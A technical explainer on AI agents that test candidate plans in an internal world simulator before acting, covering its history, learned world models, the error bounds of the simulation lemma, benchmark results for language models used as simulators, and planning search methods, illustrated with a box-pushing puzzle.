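# Agents that test their plans in an internal world simulator

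## What a planner paired with a world simulator is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model with access to software tools. Some agents have two parts, a planner that proposes actions and a world simulator that predicts their results. The agent tries its proposals in the simulator first and carries out only those that succeed there. People do something similar when they picture moving a sofa around a bend in the stairs before they lift it.

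An agent that tests its plans in a simulator can catch mistakes while they waste only some computing time, before they can break an arm or delete a file in the real world. This works only to the extent that the simulator's predictions are right.

### State, percept, action, reward and policy

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards how to act. *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (Hamrick, 2019) gives the standard definitions. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, such as the shape and mass of every object in a scene. A *percept*, which Hamrick and most of the field call an "observation", is one input that reaches the agent, such as a camera image, a sensor reading, or the result of a tool call. An *action* is a change that the agent makes to the state, and a *reward* is a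 single number that measures how well the agent is doing. A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the agent has perceived to an action.

Three functions tie these together:

s′ = T(s, a)  r = R(s, a)  o = O(s)

Given a state s and an action a, the transition function T gives the next state s′ and the reward function R gives the reward r. The observation function O gives the percept o for a state. In the real world, T runs once per action, and nobody can run it backwards. A world simulator is a substitute for T that the agent can run any number of times from any state. Many simulators also substitute for R and O. A simulator that substitutes for O produces *simulated percepts* (also called imagined percepts), which are the same kind of input as real percepts but come from the agent's own simulator.

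An agent's observations seldom reveal the whole state. Hamrick notes that this problem can be mild, as when an agent can recover an object's speed from a few successive frames, or severe, as when each view inside a maze gives a walker little information about the layout. The agent therefore has to estimate the state before it can simulate anything from it, and an error in that estimate affects every later prediction. Many learned simulators predict in a *latent state*, a compressed internal description that leaves out much of the detail, and never reconstruct the full scene.

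An agent can act using only a policy, which takes in a percept and outputs an action without predicting where that action will lead. Researchers call this approach model-free. Such an agent is fast and can be very good with enough training, but training can discourage bad moves only after somebody or something has made them. A model-based agent uses a model of the world to work out what to do, so it can reject an action it has never taken. However, it needs more computing time, and errors in its model can lead it to choose badly.

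Planning and a trained policy work well together. According to Hamrick, the programs that reached superhuman strength at Go searched through future positions using the game's known rules, while a trained policy guided the search towards promising moves.

An agent can also use its model at different times. In what Hamrick calls decision-time planning, the agent consults the model while choosing its next action. In background planning, the model helps train a policy, which then chooses actions without the model. An agent that tests its plans before acting is doing decision-time planning, but it can also use background planning.

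### The loop

Reduced to its skeleton, such an agent runs like this:

```
1 observe:   p = percept from the world; s = estimate_state(p); failures = none
2 propose:   plan = planner(s, goal, failures)
3 simulate:  predicted = simulator(s, plan)
4 score:     ok, failure = check(predicted, goal)
5 revise or accept:  if not ok, add failure to failures and go to 2
6 act:       carry out the first action of plan in the world
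7 compare:   set the next percept against the predicted one; correct s or the simulator; go to 1
```

Lines 2 to 5 are a case of *generate-and-test*, in which the agent proposes candidate plans and then checks each one, instead of constructing a correct plan directly. Line 3 produces a *rollout*, a chain of simulated steps that each start from the predicted result of the previous one, so an early error carries through to later steps. The *failure signal* from line 4 may be a low score, a bare rejection, or the exact step where the plan went wrong and the reason. A more detailed signal gives the planner more information to use when it tries again.

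In line 6, the agent carries out only one action, then looks at the real result and plans again. This is called *replanning*, or model predictive control among engineers. In a very predictable setting, an agent might carry out the whole plan instead. Line 7 is the first step that can reveal a wrong simulator, because until then the agent has only checked predictions against a goal. As written, the loop never ends if no plan passes, so a working agent needs a limit on how long it simulates.

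Lines 1 and 3 can both yield percepts in the same format. An agent that confuses simulated percepts with real ones will either count a job as done when it has only predicted the result, or treat actual damage as a simulated outcome it can discard. A *source mark*, meaning any label or separation that records where an input came from, guards against both errors.

### A box-pushing puzzle

A walled room has four columns and three rows. Squares are labeled (column, row), with row 1 at the bottom. The robot (R) starts at (1,2) and the box (B) starts at (2,2). The target (X) is at (3,1).

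```
row 3    .  .  .  .
row 2    R  B  .  .
row 1    .  .  X  .
column   1  2  3  4
```

The robot has four actions, which move it one square up, down, left or right. If the box is in the way, the robot pushes it one square ahead, and if a wall blocks the robot or the box, nothing moves. The robot cannot pull the box. Each percept gives the positions of the robot and the box, which in this puzzle is the whole state. There are only 132 possible states, because the robot can be on any of twelve squares and the box on any of the other eleven. The reward is 1 when the box reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

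Suppose that the planner proposes two plans. One is *right, up, right, down*. The other is *right, right*. A correct simulator predicts the following positions:

| Step | First plan | Robot | Box | Second plan | Robot | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1,2) | (2,2) | | (1,2) | (2,2) |
| 1 | right | (2,2) | (3,2) | right | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| 2 | up | (2,3) | (3,2) | right | (3,2) | (4,2) |
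| 3 | right | (3,3) | (3,2) | | | |
| 4 | down | (3,2) | (3,1) | | | |

*Right, up, right, down* solves the puzzle. The robot pushes the box into column 3, walks round to the square above the box, and pushes it down onto the target. This is the only one of the 256 four-move sequences that works, and no shorter sequence does.

*Right, right* leaves the box against the east wall. To push it back west, the robot would have to stand east of the box, at (5,2), which is inside the wall. The box can still move up and down column 4, but it can never return to column 3.

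A simulator that only applies the rules of movement returns just the position (4,2). The checker in line 4 has to recognise that the position is hopeless, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a checker that measures how many squares the box is from the target would rate this dead end no worse than the starting position, because the distance is two in both. A better checker could apply the rule that a box against the east wall stays in column 4, so it can't reach the target in column 3. Alternatively, it could have the simulator try every continuation. In such a small room, that means at most 33 arrangements of robot and box, none of which has the box on the target.

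Both plans start with the same push, which puts the box directly above the target, but they differ at step 2. A policy trained only in rooms with the target at the far end of the row might well push again, and a person would then have to go in and move the box. An agent with a simulator and a decent checker runs into the same problem in a rollout, while the real box is still at (2,2).

### Where the idea came from

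In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. A thinker translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation or an action. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations so that the result follows the height of the water. An engineer can also try out bridge designs in the head, which is cheaper, faster and more convenient than building each bridge and sending a train over it. Craik argued that an organism that carried a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and respond to situations before they arose.

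Craik also warned that any model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. This is a more serious problem for a machine that searches than it was for Craik's engineer. A planner that runs thousands of candidate plans through a simulator is quite likely to find one that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed, and to choose it because of that prediction. This is called *simulator exploitation*.

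Early AI research contributed generate-and-test, a programming method in which one routine produces candidate solutions and another checks them. The philosopher Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, started from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them. As Godfrey-Smith (2018) summarizes it in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Dennett argued that some generate-and-test process must underlie every adaptive improvement, whether it comes from evolution or an individual's learning.

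Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, later arranged such processes as the storeys of a tower. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which natural selection tests by killing off the bad ones. Skinnerian creatures try out actions one by one and repeat those that bring a reward, which works unless an early error is fatal. Popperian creatures weed out the worst options before they act. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". For this to work, Dennett pointed out, the creature needs an inner environment that mostly favours the same actions as the real world would. The inner environment doesn't have to be a replica of the world, since a replica of a hot stove would burn a creature that imagined touching it.

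The tower is open to dispute as natural history. Godfrey-Smith reports that two psychologists, Russell Gray and Alex Taylor, worry that it looks too much like the old ladder of nature, whereas evolution produces branching trees. He also asks which abilities depend on earlier ones. The dispute doesn't affect the engineering distinction, because a designer can build a Popperian machine whatever order animals evolved in.

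Neuroscience has its own version, the simulation hypothesis, which holds that thinking is simulated behaviour and perception. The brain can start an action without moving the body, and it can produce sensory activity without an outside stimulus. If a simulated action also triggers the perception that would normally follow it, that perception can prompt another simulated action, and so on while the body is at rest. Such a chain is a rollout. It depends on the link from simulated action to simulated perception, which is the part of the hypothesis with the least direct evidence.

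Two papers from 1990 put learned simulators into working programs. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber coupled two neural networks. A controller chose actions, and a model network learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carried the reward. The controller then adjusted itself by tracing predicted pain back through the model to the actions that had led to it. Schmidhuber noted that a learned model may be wrong, and that a controller that keeps repeating one action gives the model no chance to learn what other actions would do. When he tested the system on balancing a pole on a moving cart, without direct information about speeds, the best results came from a model the experimenters wrote from the known equations. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and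 Dynamic Programming*, Sutton presented Dyna, a family of designs that alternate between learning from the world and learning from a learned model of it. He cited forerunners going back to his 1981 work with Andrew Barto.

Both systems used the model mainly to train a policy. The closest ancestor of the loop above is *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990). One network proposed a plan, and a chain of model networks then predicted its course, each taking the next action and the state the previous network had predicted. The chain output a sequence of predicted rewards, which Thrun and colleagues used to measure the plan's quality and improve the plan before the agent ran it.

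### What "world model" means

A learned simulator is usually called a "world model", but the term is now used very loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, notes that people apply it to a video generator that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion properly. The essay sorts world models by their output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, and a city that looks flawless in a drone shot may not stay coherent when someone tries to drive through it. Simulators produce states, with geometry and physics that hold up when checked, and planners produce actions.

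For an agent that tests its plans, "world model" has its older meaning from reinforcement learning, a model that takes a situation and an action and predicts what follows. A physics engine and the movement rules of the box puzzle both fit this definition, although neither had to be trained. A language model fits it when the agent uses it to predict what a command would do to a set of files. A video generator that ignores the agent's actions does not fit it, however good its pictures are. The agent pairs the world model with what World Labs calls a planner.

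World Labs asks a simulator to be faithful to the structure of the world in general. An agent's simulator can often be less faithful, because it only has to be accurate about the things that make one plan better than another. In the box puzzle, the simulator must put the east wall in the right place, but it can give the box the wrong colour.

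## Choosing and checking the simulator

A simulator can predict anything from every pixel of the next camera image to a single number for how well a plan will turn out. One that predicts more gives the checker more to look at and can serve new goals, but it needs more computing time and can be wrong in more ways. The planner will run whichever simulator the designer chooses for many steps in a row, so the designer needs to know how its errors add up.

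### What a simulator can predict

The most reliable simulator is an exact copy of the environment. A Go program can apply the rules of Go, a coding agent can try a command in a duplicate of the folder, and a few lines of code reproduce the box puzzle. A copy needs no training and makes no mistakes as long as it starts from the right state. But nobody can copy a kitchen exactly, and a physics engine with slightly wrong friction is only an approximation. If an environment follows regular rules that nobody has written down, software can sometimes generate a program that reproduces them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports on a program that matched its environment bit for bit. An agent that used this program to look three steps ahead scored 7.5, the same as when it used the real environment as its simulator. A simple reactive rule scored 5.0, and random actions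 scored 3.8.

Without a copy, the designer has to train a simulator. The most direct choice is a network that predicts the next percept, such as the next video frame, from recent percepts and an action. Training adjusts the network until its predictions resemble the percepts that came next in recordings. People can look at the output, and a checker built for real camera images also works on simulated ones. But the training error gives every pixel the same weight. Predicting the wallpaper correctly therefore lowers the error far more than predicting a small key correctly, even if the plan depends on the key.

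A latent-state model predicts the next latent state instead. The best-known family comes from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, whose Dreamer agents use a *recurrent state-space model*. It splits the latent state into a deterministic memory, which carries forward what the model can work out from the past, and a random part, which covers what remains uncertain, such as what is behind a closed door. Dreamer mainly uses the model to train a policy, but PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same group, used the same kind of model to search for plans.

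V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a *joint-embedding* model. An encoder turns video into latent vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors of hidden parts of the video from those of the visible parts. Training never requires the model to turn vectors back into images, so the model can ignore detail it can't predict, like the movement of each leaf on a tree. However, an encoder that gives every video the same vector would make prediction trivial. To guard against this, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training error can't adjust directly. After training the model on more than a million hours of video, Meta's researchers used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to add a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account. The robot rates a plan by how close the predicted vector comes to the vector of a goal image, rather than by predicted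 rewards.

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts even less. Its model starts from a real position, takes a sequence of actions, and outputs three things at each step: the reward, the value (the total reward to expect from there on), and the policy (which moves look promising). Training compares these with the rewards the program received, the results that followed, and the moves its search preferred. Training doesn't require the latent state to resemble the board. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though its search, unlike AlphaZero's, didn't have the rules.

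In the box puzzle, a well-trained model of MuZero's type would assign a value of zero to the position with the box against the east wall, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule for dead ends. But if the target moves to (4,1), that position becomes a good one, and the model still values it at zero, even though the walls and the robot work as before. A model that predicts positions would need only a new goal.

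Finally, a language model can describe the next state in words, such as what an agent finds when it opens a drawer or what a shop's website shows after a search. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains why one network can both choose actions and predict their results. A log of an agent's work alternates between actions and responses, so learning to continue such logs trains a model to do both. A language model can simulate without extra training and can handle situations that nobody has turned into code. But because it has learned to produce plausible text, it may predict a result that is plausible but wrong.

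### One training objective, term by term

Dreamer's model shows how a latent simulator learns. At time t, let o be the percept, a the action, r the reward, h the memory and z the random part of the latent state. The memory comes from the previous step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The model then makes two estimates of z. The estimate q(z_t | h_t, o_t) uses the new percept. The estimate p(z_t | h_t) has to do without it, as the simulator must when it predicts the future. In DreamerV3, the 2023 version, training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms over all time steps:

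L_pred = −ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is small when the latent state holds enough information to reconstruct the percept, the reward, and a flag c for whether the episode continues. It has one term for each, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual value, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

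L_dyn, the dynamics loss, trains the simulator itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero when they are the same. The marker sg ("stop gradient") prevents training from adjusting the part it is applied to. L_dyn therefore moves the blind estimate p towards the informed estimate q.

L_rep, the representation loss, has the same value but moves q towards p, which makes the latent states easier to predict. Its weight is much smaller because a latent state that contains no information is perfectly predictable but useless. The max(1, …) also helps prevent such empty states by removing the gradient once the two estimates are close.

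### How errors accumulate

Suppose each simulated step has a 0.99 probability of being right and a single mistake spoils everything after it. A 50-step rollout is then entirely right about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 0.95 per step, this falls to about 8%. The four-move solution to the box puzzle would still be simulated correctly 81% of the time at 0.95, so a mediocre simulator may be good enough for short plans.

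This calculation treats mistakes as independent and permanent, but often they are neither. After a mistake, the simulator has to continue from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. But some mistakes disappear. If the robot is really at (2,3) and the simulator has it at (3,3), two moves to the left put both at (1,3), because the wall blocks the real robot's second move.

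The *simulation lemma* turns the error of one step into a limit on the error in a plan's predicted value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. For plans of a fixed length, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simple form of the argument:

TV(μ̂_H, μ_H) ≤ min{1, H·ε}

Here μ_H is the real probability distribution over states after H steps, and μ̂_H is the simulated one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. ε is the largest TV between the real and simulated distributions after one step from the same state. If plan values lie between 0 and 1, the simulator adds at most H·ε to the value error. Any error in scoring the final state is additional.

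The proof starts with a rollout in which the real world supplies every step, then replaces the real steps with simulated ones, one at a time, starting with the last. Each of the H replacements changes the final distribution by at most ε, so the total change is at most Hε. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses this technique.

The value error also limits how much the agent can lose by trusting the simulator. When the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, it may have overrated that plan and underrated the best one, each by up to the value error, so it loses at most twice that error. If the best plan is better than the runner-up by more than that, the agent picks the best plan.

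For tasks with no fixed end, researchers usually multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1−γ), which is 50 steps when γ is 0.98. With rewards between 0 and R_max and a reward error of at most ε_r, the lemma becomes:

|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γ·ε·R_max/(1−γ)²

V is the real value of a policy and V̂ the simulated one. Errors in predicting states matter more than errors in predicting rewards because their term contains the square of 1/(1−γ). With γ at 0.98, ε at 0.01, R_max at 1 and no reward error, the limit is 24.5, when the highest possible value is 50. With ε at 0.05 it is 122.5, which is more than V and V̂ could ever differ. One of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) is there only because a longer future contains more reward, so as a share of the highest possible value, the limit grows in proportion to the horizon.

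### Why the bounds are pessimistic

ε is the worst error anywhere, including in states that the plan never reaches. The survey also gives a version that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

The lemma also treats every wrong state as the worst possible state. A simulator that always gets the box's colour wrong has the largest possible ε, yet it ranks every plan correctly. Even when errors do affect the plans' values, they may shift all the values by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

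Adding up the steps also overcounts, since a rollout can go wrong for the first time only once. In the example with 0.99 per step, the chance of any mistake in 50 steps is 39%, while H·ε gives 50%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a bound that can't be improved, even in its constants, and that grows less than proportionally with the one-step error.

Still, the lemma can falsely reassure a designer who puts the wrong kind of error into it. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when learned simulators go badly wrong over long rollouts, the likely cause is the one-step training error, which often isn't the error that the theory refers to. Suppose a ball rolls left half the time and right half the time. A network that outputs one position and minimizes the squared distance to the truth will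 put the ball in the middle, where it never goes. That prediction has the lowest squared error the network can achieve, but the largest possible total variation error.

### Three tests of a simulator

To measure one-step accuracy, the tester gives the simulator a real history and an action, then compares its prediction with what followed. This is easy to do with recordings because they already contain the outcomes. The recordings need to include bad actions, since a planner will propose some. The tester should also score separately the steps where something changes, because in an environment where little changes, a simulator that always predicts "no change" can score very well.

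A long-rollout test makes the simulator continue from its own predictions and compares the result with reality after, for example, 5, 20 and 50 steps. If the environment is partly random, a fair comparison needs many simulated runs and many real ones. The simulator must also respond to the agent's actions. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark for world models, tests whether a model can produce several coherent futures from one starting point when given different instructions, and whether it keeps the background steady while the agent moves.

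The most relevant test of a simulator used to check plans is whether plans that succeed in it also succeed in reality. The tester lets an agent find plans in the simulator, then replays the same actions in the real environment. This can't reveal good plans that the simulator rejected, because only the plans that passed are replayed. Overall accuracy can also be high even when the simulator rejects good plans. In the box puzzle, a simulator that predicts failure for all 256 four-move sequences is right 99.6% of the time, but it is useless for planning because it rejects the one sequence that works.

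### Language models as simulators

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, ran one-step and replay tests on language models in text environments. They collected logs of GPT-4o acting in four of the environments, took a public dataset for StableToolBench, and trained two small open models to predict the environment's next response. The table gives the share of predicted responses that exactly matched the real ones. The consistency ratio divides the success rate of replayed plans by the same agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment.

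| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (school science) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
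| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% | one step only |

TextWorld has a lower one-step score than WebShop but a much higher consistency ratio, partly because exact matching penalizes harmless rewording and TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways. In WebShop, the simulator has to generate search results, and the real shop has too many products for it to predict them. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio with GPT-4o as the acting agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

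Averages also hide differences between agents. Every TextWorld plan by the weak agent GPT-4o-mini succeeded in the Qwen simulator, but only 69% succeeded when replayed in TextWorld itself. All the plans by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded when replayed. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to training the simulator on a strong agent's logs, which seldom show what follows a poor action. In SciWorld, they replaced a set of GPT-4o logs with a mix of logs from four agents, equal in total size, and GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. This matters for any planner that generates many rough proposals, because the simulator will be least reliable on the bad proposals it is meant to filter out.

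Li and colleagues also let agents in WebShop simulate the final purchase, which they cannot undo, and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. All seven agents did better. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate went from 18% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 61% to 62%. More checks didn't reliably help, and with up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell to 26%.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results. It tested seven large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tool calls from 167 software environments. Each model received the complete stored state and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The models got the state right 99–100% of the time when nothing changed, but 10–23% of the time when something did, or 19–25% with step-by-step reasoning switched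 on. In a larger set, accuracy fell from 53–81% with one change to 1–6% with five.

Some of the models invented rules. In one case, the tool accepted three valid wildlife sightings, but four of the models predicted that it would reject them for reasons such as an "invalid latitude". A more worrying problem for a planner is that the models often predicted the reply correctly but the state wrongly. For four of the models, this accounted for 50–64% of failures on calls with three or more changes. An agent that sees only the reply would not notice the error until a later step depended on the state.

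The two studies are compatible, partly because Li and colleagues scored only what the agent sees, while Liu and colleagues also scored the state behind it. Li's models had also trained on logs from the environments they were tested in. When Liu and colleagues tested a small trained model on unfamiliar environments, it got 45% of all states right, just ahead of the best large model at 42%. Their measure is also harsh, because a single wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, and some fields hold clock times that no model could know. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact percentages may be out of date. But a designer still has good reason to check the stored state as well as the reply, and not to assume that accuracy in one environment carries over to another.

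Storing the state outside the language model may help the simulator stay consistent. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of a command that deletes a file and prints nothing. Many turns later, an attempt to read the file should produce an error, but nothing in the visible history shows this. Their simulator keeps an explicit record of the state, and a separate program checks each proposed change before recording it. They report that more of the agent's actions stayed valid on replay with this simulator than with an ordinary prompted one.

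Two other experiments tested planners that relied on unreliable language models. In the experiment with the synthesized program, an agent that looked two steps ahead through a language model scored 0.0, which is worse than acting at random. Unreadable replies may explain part of this result, since the software treated them as "nothing happens". *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on a game with several players. When the model had no information about the other players' moves, giving the agent more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the real one. A one-step accuracy test would not have revealed this simulator exploitation.

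### Whether a capable agent already contains a simulator

Training a policy without a simulator may not avoid these problems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any policy good enough at enough multi-step goals must contain the information a simulator needs.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1−δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can query the policy can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most:

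√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, that is about 0.075. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals, even if it often fails at them.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. In a version of the puzzle room with no box and a slippery floor, *right* moves the robot from (1,2) to (2,2) with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The agent must try this move ten times, returning to (1,2) as needed, and it chooses between two goals: succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, ties each goal to a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. When r is small, a good agent bets on more than r successes. As r rises, it switches at the median number of successes, which here is 7, so an observer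 learns that the probability is about 0.7. More tries make the estimate more precise. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and δ accounts for this.

Richens and colleagues also proved an exception for short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and it would take the same action whether that chance was 0.5 or 0.99.

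In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though their agent failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments the agent sees only partly.

The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes the original box puzzle because it has dead ends. So the theorem doesn't directly cover irreversible mistakes, the mistakes an agent most needs to simulate in advance. The agent may also know little about rare events. The error limit allows the estimated probability of a very unlikely transition to be off by a large factor, and that transition may be the one that breaks the robot's arm.

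Richens and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An outsider can extract the probabilities by asking about a long series of artificial goals, but the agent may be unable to run a rollout, compare two plans, or report why one fails. To give the agent those abilities, a designer still has to extract the model or build a separate simulator, and then connect it to a planner.

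## Proposing plans and testing them in simulation

Once an agent has a simulator, it needs a way to score simulated plans and a way to find plans worth simulating. The usual score for a plan of H actions is:

J(a_0, …, a_{H−1}) = r̂_0 + γ·r̂_1 + … + γ^{H−1}·r̂_{H−1} + γ^H·V̂(ŝ_H)

Each r̂ is the reward the simulator predicts for one step, and ŝ_H is the state it predicts at the end. V̂ estimates the total reward the agent can still collect from there, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The planner searches for the actions with the highest J. If the environment is partly random, the planner averages J over several rollouts.

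*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) uses this objective in TD-MPC, an agent that controls simulated bodies. To make a humanoid run, the agent can use short rollouts to plan exact joint movements and the value estimate to account for longer-term matters, such as which direction to run.

V̂ matters most when the reward comes after the rollout ends. In the box puzzle, suppose that γ is 0.9 and the simulator runs only two moves ahead. Neither *right, up* nor *right, right* earns a reward in two moves, so the plans would tie without V̂. But after *right, up* the robot can finish in two more moves, so a correct V̂ gives that position 0.9, and the plan scores 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729. After *right, right* the box is stuck, so V̂ is 0 and the plan scores 0.

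An agent that has only a picture of its goal, like the V-JEPA 2 robot, has no rewards to add up, so it has to use the distance between the predicted states and the goal in place of V̂.

### Random candidates

The simplest search draws action sequences at random, simulates each one, and picks the highest-scoring one. In the box puzzle, only one of the 256 four-move plans works, so drawing plans uniformly at random takes 256 tries on average. If the planner never repeats a plan, the average falls to 128.5.

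A better proposer makes a much bigger difference. The solution is *right, up, right, down*. At its four steps, the robot has three, four, three and three moves that change anything, because the others run into a wall. A proposer that picks at random among the useful moves therefore finds the solution with probability 1/(3×4×3×3), or 1 in 108. A trained policy can do better still, as long as it gives the correct move a decent probability at every step:

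| Proposer | Chance per try | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random moves | 1 in 256 | 256 |
| Random moves that change something | 1 in 108 | 108 |
| Policy that gives each correct move 0.5 | 1 in 16 | 16 |
| Policy that gives each correct move 0.7 | about 1 in 4 | 4.2 |
| Policy that gives three correct moves 0.7 and the other 0.01 | about 1 in 292 | 292 |

The last row of the table could describe a policy trained in rooms with the target at the far end of the row. It is good at three of the steps, but after the first push it almost always pushes again, which makes it slower than blind guessing. A simple safeguard is to draw half of the candidates uniformly at random, which keeps the average at or below 512 tries however bad the policy is.

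Random candidates work well when plans are short, there are few actions to choose from and the simulator is fast. Generating them requires no training, and the planner can simulate them all in parallel. But each extra move multiplies the number of possible plans by four, so there are about 10^30 plans of 50 moves. Simulating more candidates also increases the risk of simulator exploitation.

### The cross-entropy method

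Random search learns nothing from the candidates it has already scored. The cross-entropy method uses them to decide where to look next:

1. Draw a batch of plans from a probability distribution.
2. Simulate and score each plan.
3. Keep the best few, known as the elites.
4. Fit the distribution to the elites, and go back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the planner selects the best plan it has found. In the version in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024), it then returns the first action of that plan.

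Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it stops 70 cm away, and the only choice is the strength of the push. The planner starts with a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 3, and draws five candidates. The simulator predicts how far each push sends the puck:

| Strength | Predicted distance | Miss | Elite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 60 cm | |
| 2 | 20 cm | 50 cm | |
| 4 | 40 cm | 30 cm | |
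| 5 | 50 cm | 20 cm | yes |
| 8 | 80 cm | 10 cm | yes |

The two elites have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the planner draws the next five candidates from a normal distribution with those values. The ideal strength, 7, was one standard deviation from the first mean but is only a third of one from the new mean. The planner got closer just by comparing scores, without using any physics.

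The method works with almost any simulator. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019) notes that the method needs only a forward model and the scores of the rollouts, and that the sampling is easy to run in parallel.

But the distribution can narrow too early. If the elites had been 5 and 5.2, the next standard deviation would have been 0.1, and the planner would have had almost no chance of trying 7. In a closely related method, Hansen and colleagues set a minimum standard deviation to prevent this. They also add candidates from a trained policy, which influence the next round only if they score among the best.

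The cross-entropy method works well for continuous actions, such as forces and joint angles, where a plan close to a good plan is usually good too. It works badly for the box puzzle. If the score is 1 for the solution and 0 for everything else, all the plans in nearly every batch score zero, so the scores can't be used to choose elites.

### Tree search with a policy and a value estimate

Many plans start with the same moves. To simulate all 256 plans separately takes 1,024 steps, but a tree that simulates each shared beginning once needs only 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340. Guided tree search goes further and leaves most of the tree unexplored. Programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero repeat these steps:

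1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising moves to the edge of the tree.
2. Simulate one new move there and add the resulting position to the tree.
3. Ask a trained network for the value of that position and for the probability of each move from it.
4. Update the average value of every move on the path back to the start.

In step 1, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

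Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the policy's probability for that move. N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high probability under the policy, but it shrinks for each move as the search visits that move more often.

This lets the search recover from a bad policy. Suppose that after the first push in the box puzzle, the policy gives a second push a probability of 0.97 and the other three moves 0.01 each. The search tries the second push first and finds a value of zero every time. After 97 visits, the bonus for that push is proportional to 0.97/98, which is less than the 0.01 for each untried move, so the search turns to the other moves. A planner that only draws plans from the policy would keep proposing the second push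 97% of the time, regardless of the simulated results.

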